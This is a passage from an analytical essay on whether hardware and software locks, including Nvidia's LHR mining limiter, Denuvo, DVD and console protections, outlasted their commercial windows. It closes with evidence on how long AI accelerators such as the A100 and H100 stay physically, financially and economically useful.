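Graphics cards were scarce and expensive. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a miner could earn about $15 a day from an RTX 3090, and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors. Nvidia said it wanted its cards to reach gamers. In May, Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* added "better prices" to that aim. For miners, Nvidia introduced Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), separate cards without display outputs. It said these used chips that didn't meet the standard for gaming cards, so making them wouldn't reduce the supply for gamers.

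Breaking the limit did not directly lose Nvidia a sale, because miners still paid for their cards, whereas pirates pay game publishers nothing. But Nvidia still had commercial reasons for the limit. Smith notes that the mining cards fetched higher prices. The limit would also leave miners with fewer gaming cards to sell second-hand when the boom ended. In 2018, used cards sold by miners had competed with Nvidia's new ones. The loss model used for games doesn't fit well here, because breaking the limit mostly means fewer cards for players and the loss of some of Nvidia's later sales.

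### From the first limited card to the last

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September to December 2020 | The RTX 3090, 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti go on sale without a limit |
| February 25, 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with one |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver that removes most of the limit |
| Mid to late May 2021 | Nvidia ships a revised RTX 3060 and limited versions of the 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti |
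| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner restores up to 70% of full speed |
| October 2021 | The program T-Rex gets around the limit by mining two currencies at once |
| May 7, 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full bypass for some cards |
| September 15, 2022 | Ethereum stops using miners |
| October 2022 | Nvidia releases the next generation's first card, the RTX 4090, and removes the limit from the older cards |

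The limit first failed less than three weeks after launch because of Nvidia's own mistake. Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the code for the limit. It withdrew the file, but people already had copies. Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine signature, which the cards accepted, and no expiry date (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

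The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the data connection between the card and the computer. Mining machines often hold many cards on narrow connections, so this check could detect them without analyzing the calculation itself.

In May, Nvidia closed the gap for new cards with firmware that rejected any driver older than a certain version, including the leaked one. The Xbox One's fuses serve a similar purpose. The new firmware did not affect cards already sold, so buyers of the unlimited RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti kept their full hash rate. Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090.

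In December 2021 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that nobody would be able to unlock the cards completely, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). NiceHash unlocked them completely five months later. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates NiceHash's announcement to May 7.

A full bypass may have existed sooner. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* mentions that the hacking group Lapsus$ had threatened earlier that year to publish one if Nvidia did not meet its demands. It also reports that some supposed unlocking programs were malware, and that NiceHash's real one did not work for everyone who tried it. By then, Nvidia had added a newer version of the limit to the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. On May 19, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90%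 of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had restored 90% of the mining performance on those cards too.

### Nine months of partial failure

A speed limit can be partly defeated, whereas a console either runs copied games or doesn't. RedShark News puts the RTX 3060 Ti's mining speed at about 60 million hashes a second without the limit and 30 million with it. The mining program NBMiner raised the limited speed to an estimated 41 million, recovering 11 million of the lost 30 million, so about 63% of the restriction was still working. At NBMiner's advertised maximum of 70% of full speed, the figure was 60%.

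About 478 days passed between late May 2021, when these cards gained the limit, and the end of Ethereum mining. The limit worked fully for the first 83 of those days, at about 60% strength for the next 264, and not at all for the last 131. On average, it was roughly half as effective as an unbroken limit would have been. This estimate is probably too high because it ignores T-Rex's trick. The limit slowed Ethereum and some similar currencies but not others, so miners could use the card's idle capacity to mine one of the others. The income this recovered depended on the second currency's value.

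Partial speed matters because miners buy a card only if they expect it to pay for itself. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, offers a simple model of what they would pay. If miners compete until none of them makes a profit, the price of a card is

C = a × H × E × T,

where H is its hash rate, E is the price of Ether, T is the time over which it will mine, and a is the amount of Ether paid per unit of hash rate per unit of time. The model leaves out electricity.

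In Wilson's data for the summer of 2021, an RTX 3060 Ti resold for an average of $1,027, or about $17 per million hashes a second. At that rate, a miner would pay about $510 for a card with a working limit and about $700 for one running NBMiner, which partly bypassed the limit. Nvidia's list price was $399, so miners would have been willing to pay more than list price even if the limit had held. Electricity costs would lower both estimates, probably by a larger proportion for the slower card. These estimates suggest that a 50% cut could reduce miners' demand for the cards but was too small to end it while Ether was so valuable.

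### Did players get more cards or cheaper ones?

The best price series comes from the German site 3DCenter, which compared shop prices with the makers' list prices. It includes cards from Nvidia's rival AMD, which did not limit mining, so AMD's prices give some idea of how Nvidia's would have moved without the limit.

| Time | Nvidia RTX 30 series, % of list price | AMD RX 6000 series, % of list price |
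|---|---|---|
| Peak in May 2021 | 304 | 214 |
| Early August 2021 | 150 | 153 |
| August 29, 2021 | 159 | 164 |
| September 19, 2021 | 170 | 174 |
| Around January 2022 | 189 | 185 |
| Spring 2022 | 114 | 107 |
| Late June 2022 | 102 | 92 |

Between May and August 2021, Nvidia's prices fell by about half and AMD's by 29%. Nvidia introduced most of its limited cards in late May, so the limit could explain the difference, which is the strongest evidence in the limit's favour. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Prices Are Falling Faster Than AMD RX 6000 GPUs* (2021) reports that Nvidia's prices stayed above 300% only briefly, so the comparison starts from an unusual peak. Miners rushing to buy the last unlimited cards may have helped cause that peak.

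Demand from miners was also falling for other reasons. Ether had lost almost 20% of its value in the week before Nvidia extended the limit, and China was banning cryptocurrency mining. George, Han and Salvo (2026) found that the ban reduced electricity use in China's mining provinces and that some of the mining moved abroad. They did not study card prices, but a sudden loss of miners could have lowered those too. If miners preferred Nvidia's cards, the loss would have lowered Nvidia's prices more than AMD's.

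If the limit had been keeping Nvidia's prices down, the partial bypass in August should have pushed them up relative to AMD's. Between early August and September 19, Nvidia's prices rose by 20 percentage points and AMD's by 21. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* (2021) attributes the increase to changes in supply. Either the limit hadn't been affecting prices much, or miners were slow to respond to the bypass. The two makers' prices were still within four points of each other around January, according to 3DCenter figures relayed in a forum post by silversurfer (2022).

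The full bypass had no visible effect on prices either. Thubron's *Graphics cards drop to their lowest price in 15 months* shows that they had already fallen to 25% above list in March 2022, and they kept falling after NiceHash's announcement. Tom's Hardware's *AMD GPU Prices Dip 8% Below MSRPs in Latest European Survey* (2022) put Nvidia's cards 2% above list in late June, and 3DCenter's later figures in Notebookcheck show further falls, with the RTX 3090 Ti 40% below list. These prices are weak evidence of what the limit had achieved earlier, because mining earned much less by then.

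Wilson's study shows that miners still influenced some prices after May 2021. From June to early September, a 1% rise in the price of Ether was associated with a 0.22% rise in the resale price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cheapest cards for their hash rate. The RTX 3070 and 3090 showed no significant link. When Wilson extended the data to December, the figure for the RTX 3080 fell to 0.15% and the link for the RTX 3060 Ti disappeared. Wilson connects the change to the approaching end of mining. The growing number of limited cards could also explain it, but the study did not separate limited cards from unlimited ones.

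There is even less evidence on who bought the cards. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021) reports that over 80% of the GeForce cards of that generation shipped from May to July 2021 had the limit. That figure doesn't show who bought the cards, so it doesn't support the inference in TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* that most went to players. In its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*, Nvidia acknowledged "limited visibility" into the effect of mining on demand.

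Some miners bought cards with the limit. Notebookcheck repeats interviews with one miner who reported using about 20 of them and another who bought them because scalpers were taking everything else. NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all", but it had reason to say so because it sells services to miners. A few interviews can't show how many other miners the limit deterred.

Sales of Nvidia's special mining cards might have shown whether miners were moving away from gaming cards. They were $155 million in the quarter to early May 2021 and $266 million in the next, when Nvidia had expected $400 million. Sales fell to $105 million and then $24 million in the following two quarters. The total of $550 million was about 4% of Nvidia's gaming revenue that year. Few miners therefore took Nvidia's alternative, although China's mining ban and the expected end of Ethereum mining would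 have discouraged them from buying any equipment.

The limit probably reduced what some miners would pay for a new card, because they would earn less from it. Nobody seems to have measured how many more cards reached players as a result, but the price series is consistent with a small effect.

### Three windows for one lock

| Possible window | When it closed | At the partial bypass, August 2021 | At the full bypass, May 2022 |
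|---|---|---|---|
| Card shortage | Around late June 2022 | Nvidia's prices over 50% above list | About 14% above list |
| Ethereum mining | September 15, 2022 | 13 months left | Four months left |
| RTX 30 generation | October 2022 | About 30% of revenue earned | About 82% of revenue earned |

The limit looks most successful when judged by whether it lasted through the shortage. If the shortage ended when Nvidia's cards were back near list price, the full bypass came about seven weeks before the end. By then, the markup over list price had fallen by more than 90% from its May 2021 peak. A bypass that restores mining speed does gamers little harm when shops have cards to sell.

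Mining is the harder test, because the limit was useful for as long as anyone could profit from mining Ethereum. Miners could use some cards without the limit for the last 131 days of Ethereum mining. But PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that profits had been hard to make for much of 2022, even before Ethereum switched away from mining. In August, Nvidia (2022) reported that gaming revenue had dropped 44% in a single quarter, which had ended six weeks before mining did. So the limit failed before mining ended but may have lasted through most of the profitable period.

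The table's revenue shares for the product generation are based on Nvidia's gaming revenue from February 2021 to October 2022, some of it calculated from reported percentage changes. They are approximate because gaming revenue also includes console chips and other cards. By the usual commercial standard, 82% is a comfortable pass, but a lock added late can last through most of the remaining sales and still miss much of the product generation. The RTX 3080 had been on sale for eight months before it got the limit. New RTX 3080s had a limit that was not fully broken for less than half of the roughly 25 months between that card's release and the RTX 4090's.

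All three results look much worse if the partial bypass counts as the break. It came shortly before prices rose again, when mining had more than a year left and Nvidia had earned less than a third of the revenue.

### An end date that kept moving

A game's sales window closes gradually as people lose interest, whereas the market for Ethereum mining was due to end on a date that Ethereum's developers controlled and repeatedly missed. They planned to replace mining (proof of work) with proof of stake, a system that chooses who adds to the ledger from people who put up Ether as a deposit. In August 2021, TechSpot (2021) predicted that the change would come that year or early the next. By December the official forecast was the first or second quarter of 2022, but the change didn't happen until that September.

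If Ethereum had switched by the end of March 2022, the limit would have outlasted mining, which would have ended five weeks before NiceHash's announcement. The technology and the time taken to break it would have been the same. Whether the limit succeeded therefore depended on Ethereum's software schedule, which Nvidia didn't control.

The coming switch also reduced demand from miners, since those who expected only a few more months of income had less reason to buy any card, limited or not. In Wilson's formula, halving the time left to mine lowers the price a miner will pay by exactly as much as halving the hash rate. The two effects are therefore hard to separate in price data from late 2021 onwards.

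After Ethereum stopped using miners, breaking the limit was worth almost nothing. Nvidia removed the limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. PC Gamer tested the driver with an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that still used miners. The card's speed rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second, but breaking even would have taken about 600 million at the same power consumption. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) suggested that Nvidia might be trying to clear old stock. PC Gamer found that implausible because so few miners were left to buy it.

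### Whether Nvidia named a period

Wuebbling's two announcements and Nvidia's financial commentaries give no end date or minimum life for the limit. The nearest thing to a target is Nvidia's forecast of how long the shortage would last. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Q2 Earnings On Booming Gaming Demand* reports that in August 2021 Nvidia expected the shortage to last through 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA* (2021) reports that in December Kress said supply would improve in the second half of 2022. The full bypass came at least eight weeks before the improvement forecast in December.

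Nvidia also knew that mining might end first. The Block's *Nvidia* (2021) reports that the company was already warning in May 2021, when miners earned more than $2 billion in a month, that Ethereum's switch could reduce demand for its cards. But Nvidia never publicly tied the limit to the date of the switch. Its specific claims were about the limit's strength. Del Rizzo cited a secure handshake, and Kress said a full unlock was impossible. Nvidia itself undermined the first claim within weeks, and NiceHash disproved the second.

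## Whether the locks outlasted their windows

Under the rule proposed above, a lock outlasts its window if it holds until the product has earned more than half of its revenue. In the five cases, only the Xbox One's lock clearly did, although most of the products sold well. Denuvo outlasted the window on some games but not others, and whether Nvidia's mining limit did depends on which bypass counts as breaking it.

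| Lock | Window | Who named it, and when | Time to break | Value earned before the break | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Year of the Dragon* | First two months | Dodd, 2001, after the crack | Just over two months | At most about half of sales | Over three million copies |
| Denuvo | "Initial sales window"; 14 days; 12 weeks | Denuvo, 2016; Irdeto, 2018; Volckmann, 2024 | From a day before release to 193 days | From none to over 99% of revenue | A crack cuts weekly revenue by about 19% |
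| DVD (CSS) | Until at least February 2006 | Nobody at the time | Two and a half years | About 1% of discs | Studios' largest source of income |
| Blu-ray (AACS) | Life of the format | Nobody at the time | Under a year | About 1% of discs shipped by 2009 | Much smaller than DVD |
| Blu-ray (BD+) | Ten years | Doherty, an outside analyst, 2007 | About five months | 16% of discs shipped by 2009 | As above |
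| Xbox One | Generation, to November 2020 | Later observers | Over 12 years | Essentially all consoles | PlayStation 4 sold more than twice as many |
| Switch | Generation, to June 2025 | Nobody at the time | 14 months | Under 12% of consoles | Over 150 million consoles |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Card shortage, Ethereum mining or product generation | Later observers | Six months (partial), 14 months (full) | About 30% or 82% of revenue | Small effect on card prices, if any |

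### What the makers said they wanted

The evidence that makers judged their locks by the commercial window is good only for locks that protected one title at a time. While some of its games were still uncracked, Denuvo said it aimed to protect the initial sales window, and the trade press soon took that aim for granted. TechPowerUp remarked that Denuvo had always aimed only for a "protection window". Insomniac also set out only to delay the pirates, though Dodd gave the two-month figure after the crack.

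Platform makers did not say how long their locks needed to last. The disc industry's term "speed bump" described which people the lock should stop. Macrovision advertised that BD+ could respond to new threats, conceding that breaks would come. Microsoft set its target for the Xbox One in dollars, and Chen presented the console's nearly six years without a crack as a record, without mentioning how long it had needed to hold.

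Outsiders later set the commercial window by which the Xbox One's lock is judged. After the 2026 break, a commenter on Hacker News called Microsoft's effort "a success when it gave them a year" and a triumph when it lasted the generation. Outsiders have also attributed stricter aims to Microsoft. XboxDevWiki states that the first Xbox's lock was supposed to make copying impossible. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Xbox Security* (2006) objected to the same claim, asking whether Microsoft had ever said so and doubting that its product managers could agree on what success meant.

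Nvidia claimed that nobody could remove its limit. On the day the limit was fully bypassed, TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* offered a more forgiving standard, suggesting that the news might not be as bad as it sounded because Ethereum would soon stop using miners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* makes a similar point in its title.

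Platform makers may have had private targets for how long their locks should last. A console maker trying to attract publishers has little reason to announce when it expects piracy to start. But the publicly stated targets for discs, consoles and graphics cards were about cost, deterrence and permanence, and the commercial window is mostly a later interpretation.

### Products that thrived after the break

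DVD and the Switch earned most of their money after attackers had broken their locks. In an earlier generation of consoles, the ones hacked sooner sold more. Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) puts the time to the first hack at one month for Nintendo's Wii, 12 months for the Xbox 360 and about four years for the PlayStation 3. By late 2010 the Wii had sold over 70 million units, the Xbox 360 over 40 million and the PlayStation 3 over 35 million, according to the abstract of bushing, marcan and sven's *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), the talk in which fail0verflow presented its PlayStation 3 break.

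The sooner a console's lock was broken, the more the console sold. With only three consoles, that order would occur by chance one time in six, and the Wii was also the cheapest. The figures suggest that other factors affect sales much more than the strength of the lock, but not that a weak lock helps sales.

A better explanation for why the Wii's break did so little visible harm may be that few owners modified their consoles. The talk's slides list one million users of the Homebrew Channel, a menu for running unofficial programs, among 73 million consoles, or about 1.4%. This figure leaves out pirates who used modchips instead, so the true share of modified consoles was higher.

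The first PlayStation is a reason not to generalize from these successes. Bruce on Games' *Game piracy*, by a former employee of the publisher Codemasters, says that modchips became nearly universal, game sales collapsed and Codemasters had to lay off about 60 people. It counts 100 games published in 1999, 78 in 2000 and 33 in 2001, although Sony kept making the console until 2006. Piracy can't account for the whole fall, because the PlayStation 2 arrived in 2000 and publishers would have moved to it anyway. *Year of the Dragon* also sold millions of copies during the reported collapse.

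Still, the account describes a kind of piracy that mostly did not affect DVD and the Switch. Pirates sold copied discs door to door and at car boot sales, so once a console had a modchip, its owner needed no skill or patience to get another game. The share of later revenue lost to copying probably depends more on how easily people can get copies than on when the lock was broken.

### Locks that held because few people attacked them

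The Xbox One's lock was strong, but attackers also had less reason to break it. Many of the console's games were available on PC, and Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* confirms that owners could switch any retail console into a mode for running their own software. The time it takes to break a lock therefore reflects attackers' interest as well as the quality of the design.

Steil found the same problem in older consoles. Nintendo's GameCube had rather weak security but lasted 12 months, compared with four for the original Xbox, because hackers ignored it until they had finished with the Xbox, which was more powerful. Steil also argued that the PlayStation 3 lasted so long because Sony let owners install Linux, and that hackers would never have broken it if Sony had kept that option.

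The dates fit Steil's argument better than the withdrawal of Linux in April 2010 suggests, because Sony had already left the option out of a slimmer model in September 2009, four months before Hotz announced a partial break. But readers objected strongly to Steil's broader claim that nobody in the table hacked a device in order to run copied games. One reader, who described developing such a hack, said the talk of home-made software was often a cover. The prediction that an open PlayStation 3 would have stayed unbroken is also impossible to test.

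Legal action can have a similar effect. Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, reported that DenuvOwO stopped releasing bypasses after Irdeto sued another cracker, while other cracks continued. The lawsuit did not strengthen the protection code in games already on sale.

A maker who only wants to know whether the product was safe can ignore all this, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse the design in another product. Attackers who weren't interested in the first product may try to break the same circuits in the new one.

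### Windows that close when demand ends

Nvidia's mining limit no longer mattered once Ethereum stopped paying miners. If Ethereum had done so six months earlier, as its developers had once forecast, the limit would have outlasted Ethereum mining.

Demand may also have affected the date of the break. Wccftech noted that NiceHash released its full bypass when the mining craze was "at its lowest". NiceHash sells mining services, and it might have had other reasons to delay the release or put less work into it. But if attackers lose interest when they have less to gain, a lock near the end of its commercial window will tend to last until the window closes, and its maker will be tempted to credit the lock rather than the fall in demand.

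While the limit held, older cards without it often sold second-hand at a premium, according to Notebookcheck, which expected the bypass to affect the older cards' value. This suggests the limit made new cards less attractive to miners, but it doesn't show that players got more of the new cards.

Console makers have some control over when their commercial windows close. Microsoft ended the Xbox One's generation by releasing a successor. A maker that launches a new console early shortens the time its old lock has to remain unbroken.

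### What a product's success says about its lock

A product can succeed commercially even if its lock is broken during the window, as DVD and the Switch did. A lock that lasts through the window doesn't guarantee success either. The Xbox One's lock outlasted the console, but the PlayStation 4 sold more than twice as many units even though hackers repeatedly broke its software.

Denuvo could hold for its full twelve weeks and still do little to keep a game from being copied, because pirates could copy a version made for another platform. In an announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Denuvo*, Irdeto warned that pirates could play a game's Switch version on a PC from the first day, bypassing the strong protection on the PC version. Irdeto was selling a product to prevent this, but its reasoning is sound.

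A lock's value is the difference between what the product earned and what it would have earned without the lock. A product's success doesn't measure that difference, so these cases don't show that locks are worthless. DVD, for example, could have lost several billion dollars to copying and still have been a great success.

Volckmann's study of Denuvo comes closest to measuring that difference, because it can draw on what Volckmann, quoted by TweakTown, calls "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked". Volckmann estimates that delaying a crack from the first week until six weeks after release saves about 15% of revenue. I think the exact figures are uncertain, but the benefit is real where sales come early and games would otherwise be cracked quickly.

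A similar study of a disc format or console would be much harder. One break exposes every title on the platform at about the same time, so there are few unaffected titles to compare with the affected ones. The lack of a measured benefit for platform locks is therefore weak evidence that they had none.

### Choosing the window after the break

If attackers broke a lock on day T, the lock outlasted any commercial window shorter than T days but not a longer one. Someone who chooses the window after the break can therefore call the same lock a success or a failure.

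| Lock | A window it outlasted | A window it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Denuvo on *Soulcalibur VI* | First three days | Irdeto's 14 days |
| DVD | Until studios had committed to the format | Until half the discs had shipped |
| BD+ | Until Toshiba gave up HD DVD | Ten years |
| Switch | First Christmas | Until Nintendo had sold half the consoles |
| Nvidia's limit, full bypass | Until most of the price markup had gone | Until mining ended |

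Every window in the middle column has a plausible commercial reason, which makes the problem hard to spot. Of the games and devices compared here, only games that pirates could play by release day, such as *Pragmata*, had locks that would count as failures whatever window was chosen.

The time a lock lasted also depends on the starting date chosen. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the PlayStation 3 was impenetrable for four years. The slides by bushing and colleagues give that figure too, along with a second of 12 months, counted from when Sony began closing the console to Linux. If Hotz's partial break also counts, the time to break ranges from about four months to just over four years.

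### What has to be fixed in advance

To be testable, the standard needs a window, a tolerated loss and a definition of a break, all written down before release. The window needs a starting event and an end that the lock's performance can't influence. "The first weeks" doesn't meet this requirement, and "until the successor" meets it only if the maker commits to a date.

The tolerated loss largely determines the window. If the share of revenue still to come shrinks as e^(−T/L), and copying takes a share d of it, the shortest window that keeps the loss down to ℓ is

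W = L × ln(d / ℓ).

On the sales curve reconstructed for Denuvo games, L is about four and a half weeks and d is 19%. A publisher willing to lose 5% of revenue needs a lock that holds for six weeks, and one willing to lose 1% needs thirteen. One willing to lose 19% needs no lock, so its window is zero. DVD was close to this extreme. When CSS was broken, about 99% of DVDs had yet to ship, so the loss was nearly as large as d. CSS therefore passes only if the studios could accept losing almost all the revenue that copying would take.

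Even the full bypass of Nvidia's limit came before the shortage, mining or the product generation ended. The limit therefore passes the test only if the tolerance allows a lock to fail before its window closes, and Nvidia never said how much of the window the limit needed to cover.

The definition of a break has to say what the attack must achieve, at what cost and on which units. The Xbox One has several candidates:

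- 3mdeb's notes on Chen's 2019 talk describe a group that stripped an Xbox chip layer by layer and broke its security features. The notes don't say which model. If it was the Xbox One and laboratory attacks count, the lock failed before the generation ended.
- The developers of the 2024 exploit said it was not a jailbreak and did not allow piracy, according to De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. It gave owners control of the part of the system that runs apps. Microsoft soon patched it and withdrew the app it relied on, as Xbox One Research (2024) recorded, but a Hacker News commenter later described using it to copy games.
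- The 2026 attack works only on the original 2013 models, according to The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026).

A maker could reasonably choose any of these definitions if it did so before knowing the results. It might define a break as a public method that costs the owner less than $600 and runs copied games on at least a tenth of the units sold. A definition also needs a standard of proof. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* announced a break based on a leaked picture and confirmation from a Facebook group.

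The 14-day window that Irdeto named in 2018 is specific enough to test on *Pragmata*, a game released eight years later. The full crack took about a month, so the game's protection met the target unless a bypass also counts as a break. Doherty's ten-year prediction for BD+ was wrong by more than nine years under either definition.

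## How long AI accelerators stay useful

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 or H100 of 2022. Its useful life is the closest equivalent to a commercial window, because a lock on the chip matters only while somebody wants to run it. Published estimates range from one year to nine or more, partly because "useful life" has three meanings. A chip's physical life ends when it fails, its accounting life ends when the owner has written off its cost, and its economic life ends when running it is no longer profitable.

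Most accelerators keep working well beyond the three years that some proposals for chip locks assume, and cloud companies generally depreciate them over five or six. It is harder to determine how long they stay profitable to run, but the evidence from 2026 so far supports the longer estimates.

### How often the chips fail

The most detailed public data come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of its A100s over 895 days and 608 of its H100s over 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s with memory faults. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) converts these counts into yearly replacement rates of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At those rates, about 98% of the A100s and 95% of the H100s would still be working after six years.

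Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate for the H100 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, though even 3% would leave 83% of the chips working after six years. Conditions on Delta were also gentle, since the chips were liquid-cooled and busy about half the time or less. The counts leave out the initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced faulty hardware. Cui, Patke and colleagues' *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found severe memory errors, mostly during testing, on six of 848 cards.

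The A100s' error rate showed no clear trend over two and a half years, so there was no sign of wear yet. The H100 may have a weakness in its memory. The H100s on Delta failed to replace a faulty memory row eight times in 146 days, while the A100s had no such failures in 895 days. Both chips have up to 512 spare rows for these replacements, but the H100s had 2.4 times as much memory to protect.

Older systems provide longer records. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a serious memory error of one common type. Cooling makes a large difference. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites a study of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled cages, over 95% of chips survived three years. Over 90% of chips in the coolest positions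 within those cages survived six years, as did over 60% in the warmest.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, 148 times because of faulty chips and 72 because of their memory. TrendForce relays a much higher failure rate extrapolated from these figures, 9% a year and 27% over three years. But as Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions, not replaced cards. On Delta, for example, one memory error ended a user's job and put a machine out of service for 19 hours, after which it accepted new work.

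*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites a worse record at IBM, with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and many cases needing repair by the vendor. Those rates cover hardware in general, and repaired equipment can return to service.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton CITP, argued in late 2025 that AI chips last only one to three years. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* based its claim about physical lifespan on an estimate by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the estimate to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor, probably taken from a service that pays insiders to answer analysts' questions. The architect said, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", which sounds more like a guess than a measurement. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server.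 Goedecke acknowledges that Amazon may have had spares, but the measured rates also make a three-year limit very unlikely.

### How long companies take to write them off

In its accounts, a company spreads the cost of a chip over the chip's expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported costs if the company assumes a four-year life and $5,000 if it assumes eight years. The longer assumption raises reported profits in the early years, although the business itself is the same.

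theCUBE Research, a firm of technology analysts, found that the large cloud companies had settled on about six years by 2023, before most of their spending on AI. Microsoft's filings give only a range of two to six years. Amazon extended the life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024. A year later it cut the figure back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the effect that year at $1.4 billion of extra depreciation and $1.0 billion less net income.

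The investor Michael Burry thinks such estimates are still far too long, and calculates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the estimated lives are unreasonable and blames the accounting rules instead. Under American rules, companies don't have to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and they apply a changed estimate only to later years.

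Suppose the owner of the $40,000 chip first assumes it will last six years, then decides after two that it will last only four in total. The yearly depreciation charge is $6,667 for the first two years and $13,333 for the last two, even if the chip did the same work throughout. Zeoli's objection is different: a chip earns most of its money early, so equal yearly charges overstate early profits even if six years is the right life.

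Depreciation schedules don't determine when a chip leaves service. Amazon doesn't have to switch off a server after five years, and a chip that its owner has fully written off may still be profitable to run. Rajgopal also warns that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounting was right or that the investment earned enough.

### When running an old chip still pays

Kshirsagar's stronger argument is about obsolescence. Nvidia's newer GB200 runs AI models four to five times as fast as the H100, and Nvidia releases new chips about every year. According to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had begun spacing out its purchases so that its chips would not all become obsolete at once.

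An old chip can stay profitable after a faster one comes out. The owner has already paid for it, so if there is power to spare, it makes sense to keep running the chip as long as it earns more than it costs to operate. In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argued that rents had already fallen almost to operating cost. In December 2025, an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of over $8, and an A100 for $1.35.

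Electricity costs far less than the $1.35 an hour that an A100 rents for. The chip draws about 400 watts. If cooling and the rest of the server use as much again, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 8 cents an hour. Staff, space and networking add to this, but they would have to cost more than $1.25 per chip per hour before running an A100 lost money at that rent. The rent may be too low to repay what the owner spent on the chip, which is the point Kshirsagar needs for the argument about accounting, but that is no reason to switch the chip off.

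The case for replacement is stronger in a data centre with no spare power, because an old chip uses electricity that could run a better one. Goedecke gives rough figures for Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. Replacing two A100s with one B100 would give up $2.70 an hour in rent. At $40,000 spread over four years, the B100 would cost $1.14 an hour, so it would have to earn more than $3.84 an hour to justify the swap. If customers paid the same price for the same work, it would earn $6.75 an hour. The swap looks worthwhile, although this calculation leaves out the cost of new servers and cooling.

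Somebody with spare power might buy the A100s. Kshirsagar thinks the market for used chips is too small to support high prices but accepts that old chips will find buyers. This matters for a lock because a chip computes just as well after its price has fallen. Buyers who can't get newer chips have the most reason to keep old ones. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that the research firm Alpine Macro considers Chinese demand "insatiable" and expects a black market to continue to meet part of it.

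### Old chips and rising rents in 2026

Cloud companies have kept older accelerators available for much longer than three years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, which by Zeoli's count was nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven. According to Zeoli, none of these chips was retired because it had stopped working.

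CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). The contract is better evidence of lasting usefulness than a high rent on a single day, because it commits a customer to paying even if newer chips become plentiful.

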